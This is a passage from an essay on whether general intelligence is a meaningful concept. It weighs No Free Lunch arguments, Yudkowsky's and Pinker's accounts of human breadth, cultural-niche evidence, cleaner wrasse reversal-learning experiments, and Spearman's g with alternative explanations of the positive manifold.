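| 1 | 1 | 0 | wrong | right |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | right | wrong |

Each is right in four of the eight cases, and no other algorithm could do better or worse. If A and B are both 0, for instance, the only labellings left are 000 and 001. Whatever the algorithm predicts for C will be right for one and wrong for the other. The same is true of the other three pairs of labels A and B might have.

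The proof for larger sets uses the same idea. For any unseen input, we can pair up the labellings that differ only in that input's label. The algorithm receives the same data under both labellings in a pair, so it makes the same prediction, which is right for exactly one of them.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald give an example in which algorithms share more than the same average number of mistakes. Someone guesses on three successive mornings whether the oatmeal will be tasty, knowing only how it tasted on the previous days. There are 128 possible strategies and eight possible histories. Every strategy makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three, two in another three and three in the remaining one.

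The theorem does not favour specialists over generalists, because a specialist's average error is also 1/2. Wolpert (2020) argues in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* that an algorithm does well when it is "aligned" with the problems it actually meets. Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that a system that concentrates finite energy on a few tasks should beat one that spreads it over infinitely many. Their example of a successful specialist is AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures. But they acknowledge that training on several tasks at once can improve performance when the tasks share structure. The breadth a finite system can achieve therefore depends on how much structure real problems share.

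### Whether real problems are alike

Averaging over all labellings equally amounts to assuming that the labels already seen carry no information about the rest, so a thousand sunrises would be no reason to expect another. Sterkenburg and Grünwald, following earlier critics, object that this is the same as assuming that learning is impossible.

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) make the objection more precise in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*. The Kolmogorov complexity of some data is the length of the shortest program that produces it. A million alternating 0s and 1s have low complexity, because a short program can print them. Most strings of 0s and 1s cannot be compressed much. Fewer than one in 500,000 strings of a given length have a program at least 20 bits shorter than the string itself. An average over all possible data is therefore almost entirely an average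 over data without patterns. By contrast, Goldblum and colleagues could greatly compress the labels of most of the real datasets they tried.

Goldblum and colleagues also tested whether a learner designed for one kind of problem could handle others. They used convolutional networks, which are designed for images and built on the assumption that nearby pixels are related. They converted tables of data, on subjects such as airline delays and clicks on web pages, into images in which each pixel represented one column. Nearby pixels in these images had no special relation, but the networks still made good predictions. The researchers attribute this to a preference for simple patterns, which suits many kinds of real data.

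The experiment is relevant to the shuffled optic nerve because LeCun compares the wiring of the visual cortex to a convolutional network. It did not compare normal images with shuffled ones, so he may still be right that shuffling would make vision worse. But it suggests that a learner with a specialised design can still learn about a wide range of other things.

Wolpert weights all possible problems equally as a tool for proving results, not as a claim that they are equally likely in the real world. But he denies that critics can escape the theorem just by observing that real problems have structure, since that observation alone doesn't identify which algorithm suits them. A preference for simplicity is a further assumption about the world. Sterkenburg and Grünwald also retain a weaker result that requires no averaging. Any algorithm that works from data alone fails in some situation where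 another algorithm succeeds.

Every learner has a bias, and none can succeed on every problem. But a single bias can be useful for many problems. If most of the problems people care about contain simple patterns, a learner that specializes in simple patterns will look very much like a general one.

### Brains as Turing machines

Hassabis accepts that any finite system must specialise to some degree in the problems it learns. According to The Decoder, he objects that LeCun confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis considers a system general if its architecture could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He describes human brains and AI foundation models, the large models that developers adapt to many uses, as approximate Turing machines.

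Goldfeder and colleagues take universal intelligence to mean acting intelligently in every computable environment, and they reply that humans have neither kind. They doubt that brains are even approximately equivalent to Turing machines. Even if brains were equivalent, they argue, it would make no practical difference, because people with finite time, memory and attention can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

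Hassabis has a good case on the narrow question of what brains can compute. A Turing machine follows simple instructions and uses an unlimited tape as its memory. A person with unlimited paper and patience could do the same, and so could carry out any computer program. The comparison is weaker without the extra paper, as it is for machines with limited memory. Goldblum and colleagues point out that transformers, the networks behind most language models, are not equivalent to Turing machines because they can take only a limited amount of text into account.

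But a machine that can run any program can't necessarily learn any program from data. Suppose a program tries to predict the next digit in a sequence of 0s and 1s. There is always a sequence in which each digit is the opposite of what the program predicts. That sequence is computable, because another program can generate it by running the first one and reversing each prediction. Yet the first program gets every digit wrong, and more time, memory and data won't help. Sterkenburg and Grünwald describe related results, collected by Gordon Belot, in which every computable learner has a better rival. If brains are computable, as Hassabis's comparison suggests, they cannot learn every computable sequence from data alone.

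Hassabis's claim is more plausible if learning includes being taught. Anyone who receives the program for the contrary sequence can follow it with pencil and paper. But an old home computer with enough extra memory can also run any program it is given, and few people would call it generally intelligent. Hassabis's examples of chess, science and aircraft are better evidence, because people worked these things out for themselves with limited time and memory. People have also extended those limits with writing and computers, and they invented the programs that can beat Carlsen.

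### What the argument rules out

The counting argument rules out universality for any mind with finite memory. The contrary sequence rules it out even with unlimited memory, for any computable learner that has only data to learn from. Neither argument rules out the other three meanings of general intelligence. A finite mind can be content-independent, since even a small logic program can treat every subject alike. The general factor depends on how people's test scores correlate, not on the number of possible functions. And a mind can learn a very wide variety of domains while realising almost none of those functions.

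Goldfeder and colleagues would answer that anything less than universality doesn't deserve the name "general". They object that nothing could meet a definition of AGI that covers every computable task, and that a definition that covers only some tasks is not about generality. They also question the value of a goal nobody could reach. Their view would supply the step that the original argument lacked, from "humans are not general" to "general intelligence is an empty idea".

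However, "general" rarely means "without exception". A general hospital does not treat every disease, but it still differs from an eye clinic. An unreachable standard can also be used to rank things that fall short of it, as Legg and Hutter intended with their measure of intelligence.

These arguments do not depend on the selection task. If people found the card version as easy as the bar version, their brains would still be finite and Carlsen would still lose to a computer. Limits on what a brain can store also do not explain why people fail the card version. Recording which of the four cards to turn takes only four bits, and most people find the corresponding answer when the cards represent drinkers. LeCun's counting argument would apply just as well to a finite mind that reasoned equally well about every subject. The shuffled optic nerve is his only example of a mind that copes with one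 problem and does worse on its equivalent.

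## The view that generality is breadth of learning: humans and other animals compared

Yudkowsky accepts that no finite mind can solve every problem, but he still calls human intelligence general. In *General intelligence* he describes a task that only a specialist can do, which is to identify a long random string when given its hash. A hash is easy to compute from the string but, if the method is secure, practically impossible to reverse. A trivial program with the string stored inside it can output it. No general reasoner that fits inside the physical universe could do so without inspecting that program or tricking it into revealing the string.

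Yudkowsky uses "general" to compare humans with chimpanzees, so it doesn't matter that a trivial program can beat humans at one task. He also distinguishes how broad a mind is from how good it is. For instance, a mind without the special abilities that humans evolved for running, throwing stones and outwitting one another could be worse than a human mind at most things and still be able to learn a huge variety of subjects.

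### Why breadth might come from a common ability

Humans share about 95% of their DNA with chimpanzees and have brains only about three times as large. Yet humans have worked out special relativity and built skyscrapers, though natural selection gave them no instinct for either. Yudkowsky treats this variety of achievement as the fact to be explained. His definition omits the mechanism, so people who disagree about how minds work can still agree on what they are trying to explain.

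His own explanation starts from the observation that humans are better than chimpanzees at many different things, such as building ships, forging metal and fighting with spears or swords. Evolution did not program each of these skills separately, so whatever changed in the human lineage must have made people better at smaller problems that all these dissimilar activities share.

Someone who knows a little neuroscience can suggest two problems that a captain and a smith share. Both have to assemble long plans out of short, practised sequences, which may be a job for the cerebral cortex, and correct their movements while making them, which may be a job for the cerebellum. An ancient Greek who knew nothing about the brain would probably have seen nothing in common between their work. An animal that got better at these two things would become a better captain and a better smith. Yudkowsky calls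 this example hugely oversimplified and expects the real list of shared problems to be much longer.

He also thinks people underestimate how much different tasks have in common. Learning about the brain reveals similarities that the Greek could not see, so learning more will probably reveal others, and we should allow for that in advance. But discoveries can also show that a task has less in common with others than people assumed. Yudkowsky notes that some people seriously predicted a machine would need general intelligence to play Go better than any human, but Go turned out to have a specialised solution.

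There is much better evidence that humans can learn a wide range of things than that a common ability explains this range. A mind made of many specialised programs, like the one Cosmides and Tooby describe, would also outdo a chimpanzee at shipbuilding and swordfighting.

### What would count against this view

Yudkowsky's view can easily account for the selection task results. He thinks people learn new subjects by adapting abilities that evolved for other purposes. Programmers, for example, have to represent code with visual and auditory systems that evolved for life on the savannah, which he suggests is one reason humans are so bad at programming. If people have always had to watch for cheats but have never had to check rules about letters and numbers, a general learner of this kind should do better on the bar version of the task than on the abstract one.

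Yudkowsky's view easily accommodates failures, but evidence could still refute it. If people could not learn to solve the card puzzle even with good teaching and plenty of practice, that would be one gap in their breadth, but if they were equally unable to learn most subjects remote from their ancestors' lives, they would not be broad learners at all. The view would also fail if chimpanzees raised and taught like children could learn as many subjects as children do. The idea of a common ability would lose much of its support if humans surpassed other apes in only one or two areas.

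### Old abilities applied to new subjects

In *The cognitive niche*, the psychologist Steven Pinker (2010) gives a more detailed account of where the breadth came from. He begins with a puzzle raised by Alfred Russel Wallace, who discovered natural selection independently of Darwin. Wallace thought a brain slightly larger than a gorilla's would have been enough for prehistoric life. Since natural selection does not equip animals beyond their needs, he concluded that it could not have produced minds capable of law and science, and that a superior intelligence must have guided human development.

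Pinker replies that intelligence was more useful in prehistoric life than Wallace realised. Nearly everything an animal eats is part of another organism, which has evolved poison, armour or speed to protect itself. Most animals overcome such defences only by evolving better weapons over many generations, but humans can do it within a lifetime by reasoning about causes and working together. The anthropologists John Tooby and Irven DeVore named this way of life the cognitive niche.

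Pinker illustrates this with a description of how the Yanomamö, a people of the Amazon, hunt armadillos. They light a smoky fire at one entrance of the burrow, watch where the smoke comes out, and seal those holes. After several failed attempts to dig one armadillo out, a hunter pushed a knotted vine down the burrow and twirled it. The others listened at the surface for the knot, dug where they heard it, and found the animal.

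This explains why selection might favour reasoning about animals, smoke and burrows, but not how the same minds could do algebra. Pinker therefore proposes a second ability, metaphorical abstraction, which lets people apply ways of thinking about space and force to abstract subjects with the same logical structure. If an object moves from X to Y, it is now at Y and was not there before. Likewise, if Michael gives something to Lisa, she owns it now and did not before. Pinker calls the inference about ownership "isomorphic" to the one about movement. English also uses the same verb for both, so a messenger can go to Istanbul and an inheritance can go to Fred.

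Pinker's evidence suggests that people notice the parallel and haven't simply memorised such phrases. It includes mistakes that children could not have copied from adults, such as "Can I have any reading behind the dinner?", which treats a time as a place. One event can also remind adults of another with the same structure. A man whose barber won't cut his hair short enough may think of his wife, who won't cook his steak for long enough.

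On this account, human breadth depends on applying a pattern of reasoning from one subject to another with the same form. Most people fail to do this on the card puzzle. However, Pinker does not claim that people do it readily. He notes that in most times and places people have counted exactly only as far as two, and that their intuitive physics is closer to a medieval theory than to Newton's. Some people nevertheless invented modern mathematics and physics, and he thinks everyone is capable of learning them. His examples show that people sometimes notice a shared structure, but not how often they miss one.

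### How much of the breadth belongs to culture

Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011), in *The cultural niche*, object that Pinker gives individual intelligence too much credit. They agree that humans can live almost anywhere, and that the average person is probably smarter than the average chimpanzee, at least in planning, causal reasoning and understanding other minds. But they argue that no individual is clever enough to work out alone how to survive in even one habitat.

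They ask readers to imagine being stranded in November on King William Island, in the Canadian Arctic. The Inuit survived there by wearing five-layered footwear and parkas made from caribou skins taken in autumn, when the fur is the right thickness. They built snow houses with low entrance tunnels to keep the heat in, burned seal fat in stone lamps, and strengthened their short bows with a web of sinew.

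Sir John Franklin's expedition became trapped in the ice near King William Island in 1846. It had a selected crew, a large library and food for three years, and the island was rich in game. When the food ran short, the men tried to walk out, and all of them died. The Netsilik Inuit had lived in the area for almost a thousand years. The Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen arrived in 1903 and stayed for two winters. He learned from the Netsilik how to make skin clothing, hunt seals and handle dog sleds, and he and his crew survived.

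Even people who grew up in the Arctic cannot easily recreate what their predecessors knew. In the 1820s an epidemic apparently killed the older and more knowledgeable members of the Polar Inuit, an isolated group in northwest Greenland. For about 40 years the survivors had no kayaks, bows or fishing spears. They remembered that these tools existed but could not make them, and their numbers fell. When other Inuit arrived from Baffin Island around 1862 and brought the tools back, the Polar Inuit adopted them at once.

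Supporters of the cognitive niche also think culture matters. They say that once someone has made a discovery, others can copy it cheaply, so knowledge spreads and accumulates. Boyd and colleagues answer that cheap copying alone would not make a population any better adapted. The reasoning is easiest to follow with invented numbers:

1. Suppose that behaviour suited to the local environment is worth 10 points, and that working it out for oneself costs 3. People who do so are left with 7.
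2. The first imitators copy these people and get the 10 points without paying the 3. They have more children, so imitation spreads.
3. As imitators become common, they increasingly copy one another. More of them end up with behaviour that suited an earlier time or a different place, and their average falls.
4. Imitation stops spreading when imitators also average 7. The whole population is then exactly as well off as it was when nobody imitated.

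Culture must therefore do more than save people effort. Boyd and colleagues suggest that people gain by copying only what is too hard to work out, building on small improvements made by earlier generations, and copying whoever is most successful. None of this requires much understanding. In 1824, for example, a hunter in West Greenland, Jens Reimer, tried to steady his kayak for shooting by fixing a wooden plate to the stern, like a ship's rudder. It worked badly. Younger hunters who copied him were embarrassed by their crude versions and hid them below the waterline, where they turned out to work.

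These cases are strong evidence against the idea that a clever person can improvise a way of life anywhere, but much weaker evidence against the view that generality is breadth of learning. A mind that can be taught almost any way of life is broad, even if it could not have invented any of them. Amundsen's crew had the same kind of brains as Franklin's and no more instinct for hunting seals through the ice, but they learned to live as the Netsilik did. No one expects a chimpanzee to learn that, even from patient teachers.

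The cultural objection changes our view of the ability behind human breadth, which may be less a talent for working things out than a talent for learning from others. Boyd and colleagues describe experiments in which an adult opens a puzzle box using some plainly unnecessary steps. Children copy all the steps, while chimpanzees mostly skip the useless ones and so open the box more efficiently. Copying every step is still a sensible policy for someone learning to make a parka without knowing which details matter.

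A 2007 study by Esther Herrmann and colleagues compared chimpanzees, orang-utans and two-year-old children on a large set of tests. The children did about as well as the chimpanzees on tests about the physical world, which covered space, quantities and causes. They did much better than both kinds of ape on tests about the social world, such as learning from a demonstration or judging what someone was trying to do. If humans simply had more of an all-purpose ability, the children should have led in both areas. The result therefore supports Boyd and colleagues and counts against Yudkowsky's suggestion of a common ability that improves performance everywhere.

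The similar performance of two-year-olds and chimpanzees on physical tasks doesn't count against breadth of learning itself. Human adults understand the physical world far better than chimpanzees do, so a difference must appear after the age of two. Years of learning from other people could produce it, and so could a general ability that matures slowly. A comparison at a single early age cannot tell these explanations apart.

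The contributions of brains and culture may also not be separable. *The origins of human cumulative culture* reverses the usual order of cause and effect. Other species have weaker forms of most of the abilities used to explain human culture, such as teaching and understanding others' minds, and the stronger human forms may have evolved because people already depended on culture. *Cognitive novelties, informational form, and structural-causal explanations* describes a related theory that starts from a mind much like a chimpanzee's. Small changes in tolerance of others, self-control, memory and attention could have been enough, because people then built environments in which children could learn to read and calculate.

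Klotz (2026) goes further in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* and denies that general intelligence is a property of a mind at all. On his view, to call someone intelligent is to judge how that person copes with a particular situation. Franklin's officers fit this view well, since they were capable in England and helpless on the ice. But the view makes it harder to explain why Amundsen could learn to cope in such different situations, because something about him that stayed the same from one situation to the next made that possible.

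### What it would mean for an animal to be generally intelligent

Many biologists who ask whether animals have general intelligence mean the general factor, g. They look for it by giving several tests to many members of one species. *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons* (Flaim and Blaisdell, 2024) states that a single factor accounts for about half the variation in human performance, and that tests on mice and some birds have produced a factor with similar properties.

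Other researchers are more cautious. In a 2017 review, Judith Burkart, Michèle Schubiger and Carel van Schaik judged the results for rodents and primates consistent with general intelligence, but warned that researchers still had to show that the statistical factor measured it. In 2020, Marc-Antoine Poirier and colleagues pooled several hundred correlations between animals' test results and found them weak on average.

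Even a strong general factor would be little evidence of breadth. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* points out that g describes a sample of a population, not how general any one of its members is. A species might be able to learn only three simple tricks, with healthy animals learning all three faster than sick ones. Tests of the three tricks would then yield a strong general factor, even though the species' abilities are extremely narrow. Yudkowsky similarly argues that someone who wants to know how birds stay in the air should not begin by asking why some pigeons fly better than others.

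Comparisons between species are closer to what he has in mind. In 2006, Robert Deaner and colleagues pooled studies of primates and found that some genera (groups of closely related species) tended to do better than others across many kinds of task. If each genus had only its own specialities, the rankings should have changed from one kind of task to the next.

The psychologist Euan Macphail took the opposite position. His null hypothesis was that non-human vertebrates do not differ in intelligence, either in kind or in amount. It is hard to refute because an animal can fail a test for reasons unrelated to intelligence, such as not seeing the important feature of the apparatus or not wanting the food. *Are There Differences in "Intelligence" Between Nonhuman Species?*, a review of this hypothesis, accepts the criticism that nobody has defined intelligence in a way that puts all species on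 one scale, and recommends comparing specific abilities instead. Macphail's hypothesis does not cover humans, and if it were true, the difference between humans and chimpanzees would stand out even more.

Apes of the same species sometimes differ as much as one might expect different species to. Hanus, Mendes and colleagues (2011), in *Comparing the Performances of Apes*, used a task in which an ape can get a peanut out of a tube only by adding water until the nut floats within reach. Orang-utans had solved it in an earlier study. Hanus and colleagues first tested chimpanzees and gorillas, and none succeeded. In a different population of chimpanzees, 20% solved it, while a new group of orang-utans all failed.

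They found some evidence that the unsuccessful chimpanzees had been held back by functional fixedness, the tendency to overlook a new use for something because one is used to another. Anyone who had tested only the first group would have concluded that the problem was beyond chimpanzees. In the selection task, people may similarly have the necessary ability but not recognise that the situation calls for it.

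### A choice that fish make better than apes

The closest parallel in animals to the selection task comes from the cleaner wrasse, a small reef fish that eats parasites off other fish. Some of these "client" fish, called residents, have no other cleaner within reach, so they wait their turn. Others, called visitors, can go elsewhere and often leave if the cleaner does not attend to them at once. A cleaner that serves the visitor first can usually feed from both.

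Salwiczek, Prétôt and colleagues (2012), in *Adult Cleaner Wrasse Outperform Capuchin Monkeys, Chimpanzees and Orang-utans*, turned this situation into a choice between two plates with different colours and patterns but identical food. One plate represented a resident and stayed until the animal had eaten from it. The other represented a visitor, and the experimenter took it away if the animal ate from the resident plate first. An animal that started with the visitor plate therefore got two helpings instead of one.

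The task is difficult because both choices bring the same immediate reward. An animal that goes to the permanent plate gets food straight away and has to connect its choice with the loss of a second helping. Each animal had up to 100 trials to learn this. For those that succeeded, the two plates then switched roles, and the animals had to learn the opposite choice.

| Animals | Learned the first task within 100 trials | Learned the reversal within 100 trials |
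|---|---|---|
| Adult cleaner wrasse | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Juvenile cleaner wrasse | 1 of 7 | 0 of 1 |
| Chimpanzees | 2 of 4 | 0 of 2 |
| Orang-utans | 0 of 4 | 1 of 3 |
| Capuchin monkeys | 0 of 8 | 7 of 8 |

The capuchins and orang-utans in the right-hand column had first learned the original task with extra help. For the capuchins, Salwiczek and colleagues shortened the waits between trials, put a barrier between the plates and made the plates look more different. For the orang-utans, they also repeatedly refilled the temporary tray after a correct choice, which increased the advantage.

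Adult cleaner wrasse may owe their success to practice rather than to a specialised mechanism that evolved for this choice. Nearly all the juveniles of the same species failed, and they meet visitors only about a third as often as adults do, so they have had much less practice at choosing between the two kinds of client. Maturation could also explain the difference. An inflexible instinct would not have helped the adults with the reversal, however, because visitors in nature never turn into residents.

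Salwiczek and colleagues suggest that the adult fish had already learned a rule about serving visitors first and applied it to the plates. The fish may also have treated the plates as clients. When a plate was taken away and then returned, they stroked it, as they do to placate a real client and make it stay. The primates probably saw the plates as just trays of food. They had grown up in captivity, where they were fed several times a day and rarely had to catch food that could escape.

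The apes also disliked the procedure. When they had to wait five minutes between trials, they walked off and would not come back. Even after Salwiczek and colleagues cut the wait to 90 seconds, the apes hit the trays or refused to take part. Given this behavior, and because apes are usually good at such tasks, their failure to learn the reversal is poor evidence about their intelligence.

The wrasse experiment is only partly parallel to the selection task. Wason's puzzle measures what people choose when they first see it, whereas the adult wrasse typically needed about 45 trials to learn which plate to prefer. More importantly, Salwiczek and colleagues mainly compared different species on one version of a problem. A closer parallel would test one species on the same choice with different materials.

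### The same choice with different materials

*Factors influencing the different performance of fish and primates* (Prétôt, Bshary and Brosnan, 2016) suggests that species may differ in which cue they treat as important. A cleaner wrasse chooses between the bodies of client fish, so in an experiment it may attend to the pattern on a plate. A monkey, which picks fruit, has more reason to attend to the food on the plate.

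Prétôt, Miller and Leyden (2025), in *From learning to reversal learning*, tested dottybacks, reef fish that hunt small animals and do not clean, on three versions of the choice. In the first, the plates differed in colour and pattern, as before. In the second, the plates looked alike and the food differed in colour. In the third, the plates differed but the food was hidden behind them. In every version, a fish that took the temporary option first got both. They compared the dottybacks with earlier results for cleaner wrasse from Moorea, in French Polynesia.

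| Version | Cleaner wrasse that learned within 100 trials | Dottybacks that learned within 100 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Different plates, food visible | 9 of 14 | 3 of 14 |
| Same plates, food of different colours | 6 of 8 | 3 of 11 |
| Different plates, food hidden | 3 of 8 | 3 of 11 |

The cleaners' advantage is clear in the version that most resembles their daily life, and nearly disappears when the food is hidden. Hiding the food seems to help other animals, perhaps because visible food provokes an impulse to grab whatever is nearest. Capuchins did better in that version. So did dottybacks, by a small margin, when Prétôt, Miller and Leyden counted every choice instead of only the number of fish that learned the task. However, a later paper listed on Sarah Brosnan's website reports that the cues that help capuchins are "less helpful for other primates".

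Results for individual dottybacks look even more like a content effect. Nine fish completed both the version with different plates and the version with different food. Two learned only the plate version, four learned only the food version, and three learned neither. None learned both, although the same rule solved both. Studies of the selection task in humans usually compare the success rates of separate groups, so they rarely show the same person succeeding with one version and failing with the other.

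But these results are weak evidence. One way a fish could meet Prétôt, Miller and Leyden's criterion for success was to choose correctly in at least nine of the ten trials in a session, and each fish had up to 20 sessions. A fish choosing at random would have about a one in five chance of doing this at least once. Some of the successes were probably luck, which would also explain why only one of the 12 was followed by success on the reversal. The results from the original six adult wrasse are much more convincing, because all six learned both the task and its reversal.

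Pigeons, rats and humans also find the original task hard. Grey parrots, however, learn it about as well as cleaner wrasse do, although they have no clients. One suggestion is that parrots and fish both take food with the mouth, one item at a time, so choosing in sequence comes naturally to them. If so, the advantage comes from a way of eating that many animals share, and an animal can succeed without a mechanism for dealing with clients. Cleaner wrasse also vary in ability. Only two of the nine Moorean fish that learned the original task also learned its reversal, and wrasse from crowded reefs do better than those from sparsely populated ones.

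The cleaner wrasse is more than a narrow specialist. *Cleaner wrasse failed in early testing stages* reports that the fish could not get through the first steps of working memory tests, but also lists evidence that it can learn general rules and recognise itself in a mirror. So a species can outdo apes at one task, fail another that seems basic, and still have varied abilities.

If generality means equal performance on equivalent problems, the changed materials count against animals as much as the selection task counts against humans. For Yudkowsky they do not count against animals at all, because making one choice better than an ape does not mean a fish can learn more subjects. Human difficulty with the plates does not show narrowness either. People struggle to discover the rule by trial and error, but a person who hears that one plate will disappear can usually see at once which to take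 first. No one can explain this to a wrasse, and learning from explanations is a large part of human breadth, even if Wason's explanations did not convince all his students.

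## The view that general intelligence is what mental tests share

Psychologists in Spearman's tradition base the idea of general intelligence on the positive correlations among mental tests, which they call the positive manifold. This pattern holds even for tests that look nothing alike, such as finding synonyms, repeating digits backwards and recognising a solid shape from another angle. Kovacs and Conway (2016), in *Process Overlap Theory*, call it perhaps the most replicated result in psychology. Psychologists disagree about what causes it, and in particular about whether people use a general ability on every test.

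### From school marks to a general factor

In 1904 Spearman published data on boys at an English preparatory school. He had their examination results, a ranking of their musical talent, and their scores on a test in which they heard two tones and judged which was higher. Every pair of these measures correlated positively. A correlation of 1 means that two measures put the boys in exactly the same order, and a correlation of 0 means that the two orders are unrelated. The table gives his figures for four subjects. "English" covers all lessons taught in English, including history and geography.

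| | French | English | Mathematics | Music |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | – | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| English | 0.67 | – | 0.64 | 0.51 |
| Mathematics | 0.67 | 0.64 | – | 0.51 |
| Music | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.51 | – |

Factor analysis is a way to test whether a single hidden quantity could account for such a table. Suppose each boy has some level of a common factor, and everything else that affects his mark in one subject is unrelated to what affects his marks in the others. Each subject then has a loading, which is its correlation with the factor, and the correlation between any two subjects is the product of their loadings.

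1. French and English must multiply to 0.67, French and mathematics to 0.67, and English and mathematics to 0.64.
2. Multiplying the first two figures and dividing by the third gives the square of the French loading: 0.67 × 0.67 / 0.64 = 0.70. The loading is therefore 0.84.
3. The same method gives 0.80 for English and 0.80 for mathematics.
4. Music provides a check. Its correlation with French implies a loading of 0.57 / 0.84 = 0.68, while its correlations with English and mathematics both imply 0.51 / 0.80 = 0.64. These nearly agree, so a single loading of about 0.65 fits all three.

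The square of a loading is the share of the variation in a subject that the factor accounts for. Here the squares are 0.70, 0.64, 0.64 and 0.42, an average of 60%. In large samples with more varied tests, the factor usually accounts for 40% or 50%. Computer programs apply the same idea to dozens of tests at once and look for the loadings that fit best.

The general factor also predicts the correlation between music and the tone test, a result Spearman found surprising. Estimates of the tone test's loading from the boys' scores range from 0.56 to 0.78, depending on the school subject used, and average 0.67. If music and the tone test share only the general factor, they should correlate at about 0.65 × 0.67 = 0.44. The actual figure was 0.40, and Spearman concluded that no special "musical sensitivity" linked the two. However, only 22 of his boys took music lessons, so the agreement could be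 partly due to chance.

Spearman attributed the correlations to "some common fundamental Function (or group of Functions)", which left open whether there was one cause or several. Factor analysis cannot settle the question. Kovacs and Conway point out that any table of correlations that are all positive yields a general factor on which every test loads positively. This follows from mathematics alone. Extracting g therefore summarises the positive correlations but adds no further evidence that people have a general ability.

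### Narrow, broad and general abilities

One factor cannot account for all the correlations. Spearman noticed this when he compared two Latin exercises with two French ones. After he corrected for measurement error, what the Latin exercises had in common overlapped by only 74% with what the French ones had in common. Later researchers found many such clusters of tests. For example, vocabulary correlates more strongly with reading comprehension than with mental rotation.

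In 1938 the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed replacing g with several separate "primary mental abilities", but these turned out to correlate with one another. Most later models therefore include both a general factor and more specific ones.

The American psychologist John Carroll gave this arrangement its best-known form in 1993, after reanalysing more than 400 sets of test data. His model has three levels. The bottom level contains dozens of narrow abilities, such as knowing the meanings of words or remembering a list of digits. The middle level groups narrow abilities that correlate especially strongly into broad abilities, including memory, visual perception and speed. The broad abilities also correlate with one another, and Carroll placed g at the top to account for this.

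Two of Carroll's broad abilities came from earlier work by Raymond Cattell and John Horn. Fluid intelligence is the ability to solve new problems without relying on existing knowledge or skills. Crystallised intelligence is what a person has learned, such as vocabulary. Researchers later merged the two schemes into the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model, which many designers of intelligence tests now use. The merger did not settle whether g, the top level, corresponds to anything real. Carroll believed it did and Horn did not, though both accepted the broad abilities.

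Fluid intelligence is so closely related to g that the two are almost impossible to separate statistically. The card version of the selection task also seems to require it, since few people have practised checking rules about letters and numbers. The hierarchy classifies tests by how people's scores on them correlate, regardless of the average score on each test, so it does not imply that a person will reason equally well about everything.

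### Four explanations of the same correlations

The simplest explanation is that g corresponds to a single cause. Spearman suggested a kind of mental energy, and later candidates include the speed of mental operations, brain size and the capacity of working memory, which holds information in mind while a person uses it. None is generally accepted. The integrity of the brain's white matter, one of the more promising candidates, explains only about 10% of the variation in g.

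Kovacs and Conway distinguish two claims. The first is that John used his general intelligence to answer both a vocabulary test and a mental rotation test. The second is that if John does better than most people on vocabulary, he will probably do better than most on rotation too. Correlations between people's scores support only the second claim. Testing the first requires evidence about abilities within individuals, which is less favourable. Brain damage can impair spatial ability and leave verbal ability intact, or the reverse, which would be strange if both relied on a single ability. Average scores on tests of fluid reasoning have risen by as much as 15 IQ points in a generation, while scores on vocabulary and mental arithmetic have risen by two or three points in half a century.

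Defenders of g can reply that injuries and social change affect the specific abilities lower in the hierarchy. Arthur Jensen, a leading defender, thought g reflected a property, such as speed, that affects every process in the brain, and he denied that g was itself a mental process. On this version, John's separate abilities all depend on similarly fast or slow brain processes, rather than on a general ability that he applies to different tests.

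In 1916 Godfrey Thomson showed that the correlations between tests can arise without a common cause. He supposed that the mind has many small, independent processes and that each test draws on a sample of them. Two tests correlate because their samples overlap. If two tests each use 50 of 100 equally important processes and share 25 of them, they will correlate at 25/50 = 0.5. A large set of such tests yields a strong general factor.

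Van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues repeat three objections to Thomson's theory in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (2006). Some very narrow tests have high loadings on g, although they should draw on few processes. Repeating digits forwards and backwards must use many of the same processes, yet the two tasks correlate only modestly. And if each ability depended on a sample from a common pool of processes, brain damage should impair many abilities at once, but its effects are sometimes very selective.

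Their own explanation, mutualism, is that mental processes help one another develop. A better short-term memory can help a child learn better strategies, for instance, and those strategies make more efficient use of memory. Van der Maas and colleagues compare the mind to a lake in which clean water, plants and fish support one another. Lakes that score well on one measure would also score well on others, without any single "lake factor" being responsible.

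They turned this idea into a mathematical model with 16 processes. Each process has its own limit, set by resources such as the size of the relevant part of the brain, and the other processes can raise it above that limit. In the main version, the level it finally reaches is

*final level = own limit + 0.05 × (sum of the final levels of the other 15)*.

If every limit is 3, every process ends at 12, because 3 + 0.05 × 15 × 12 = 12. If one person has a limit of 4 for a single process, that process ends at about 13.1, and the advantage spreads to the other 15, which each rise to about 12.2.

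Van der Maas and colleagues simulated 1,000 people under three sets of assumptions. When the limits were independent and the processes did not help one another, the scores were uncorrelated. When the limits were correlated, as they would be with a single underlying cause, the scores correlated at about 0.5. When the limits were independent but the processes helped one another, the scores also correlated at about 0.5, and a single general factor fitted them well. A researcher who saw only the scores could not have told the last two populations apart.

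Van der Maas and colleagues also reproduced a hierarchy with four broad factors below a general one by making the mutual help stronger among some processes than among others. In their model, the processes start out unrelated and become correlated as they develop, which fits the finding that tests in the first three years of life barely predict scores at 18. But they chose the strength of the mutual help arbitrarily, and psychologists do not agree on what the basic processes are. The simulations therefore show only that mutualism could produce the positive manifold.

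Kovacs and Conway's process overlap theory revives Thomson's idea of overlapping samples, but they identify the shared processes as executive ones, which keep a person's attention on the task and protect information from distraction. Verbal and spatial tests each require their own specific processes, but both also require executive processes, so people whose attention fails easily tend to do badly on both.

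In Thomson's theory, the contributions of different processes add up, so strength in one can make up for weakness in another. In process overlap theory, the executive processes form a bottleneck. Someone who loses track of half the questions cannot get more than about half of them right, however large their vocabulary, while someone who never loses track is limited only by specific abilities. Kovacs and Conway (2019) use this bottleneck to explain why mental tests correlate less strongly among people with high IQs, and why a person's worst performances predict g better than their best ones.

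They argue that the executive processes are not g under another name, because there are several of them and no single one has to take part in every test. They compare g to socioeconomic status, which summarises income, education and social position but does not cause anyone to have a high income. On their account, a high g likewise does not cause anyone to do well on a test.

| Explanation | Why tests correlate | Is g something in each person's head? |
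|---|---|---|
| One shared cause | A single ability or property of the brain affects every test | Yes |
| Sampling | Tests draw on overlapping sets of small processes | No |
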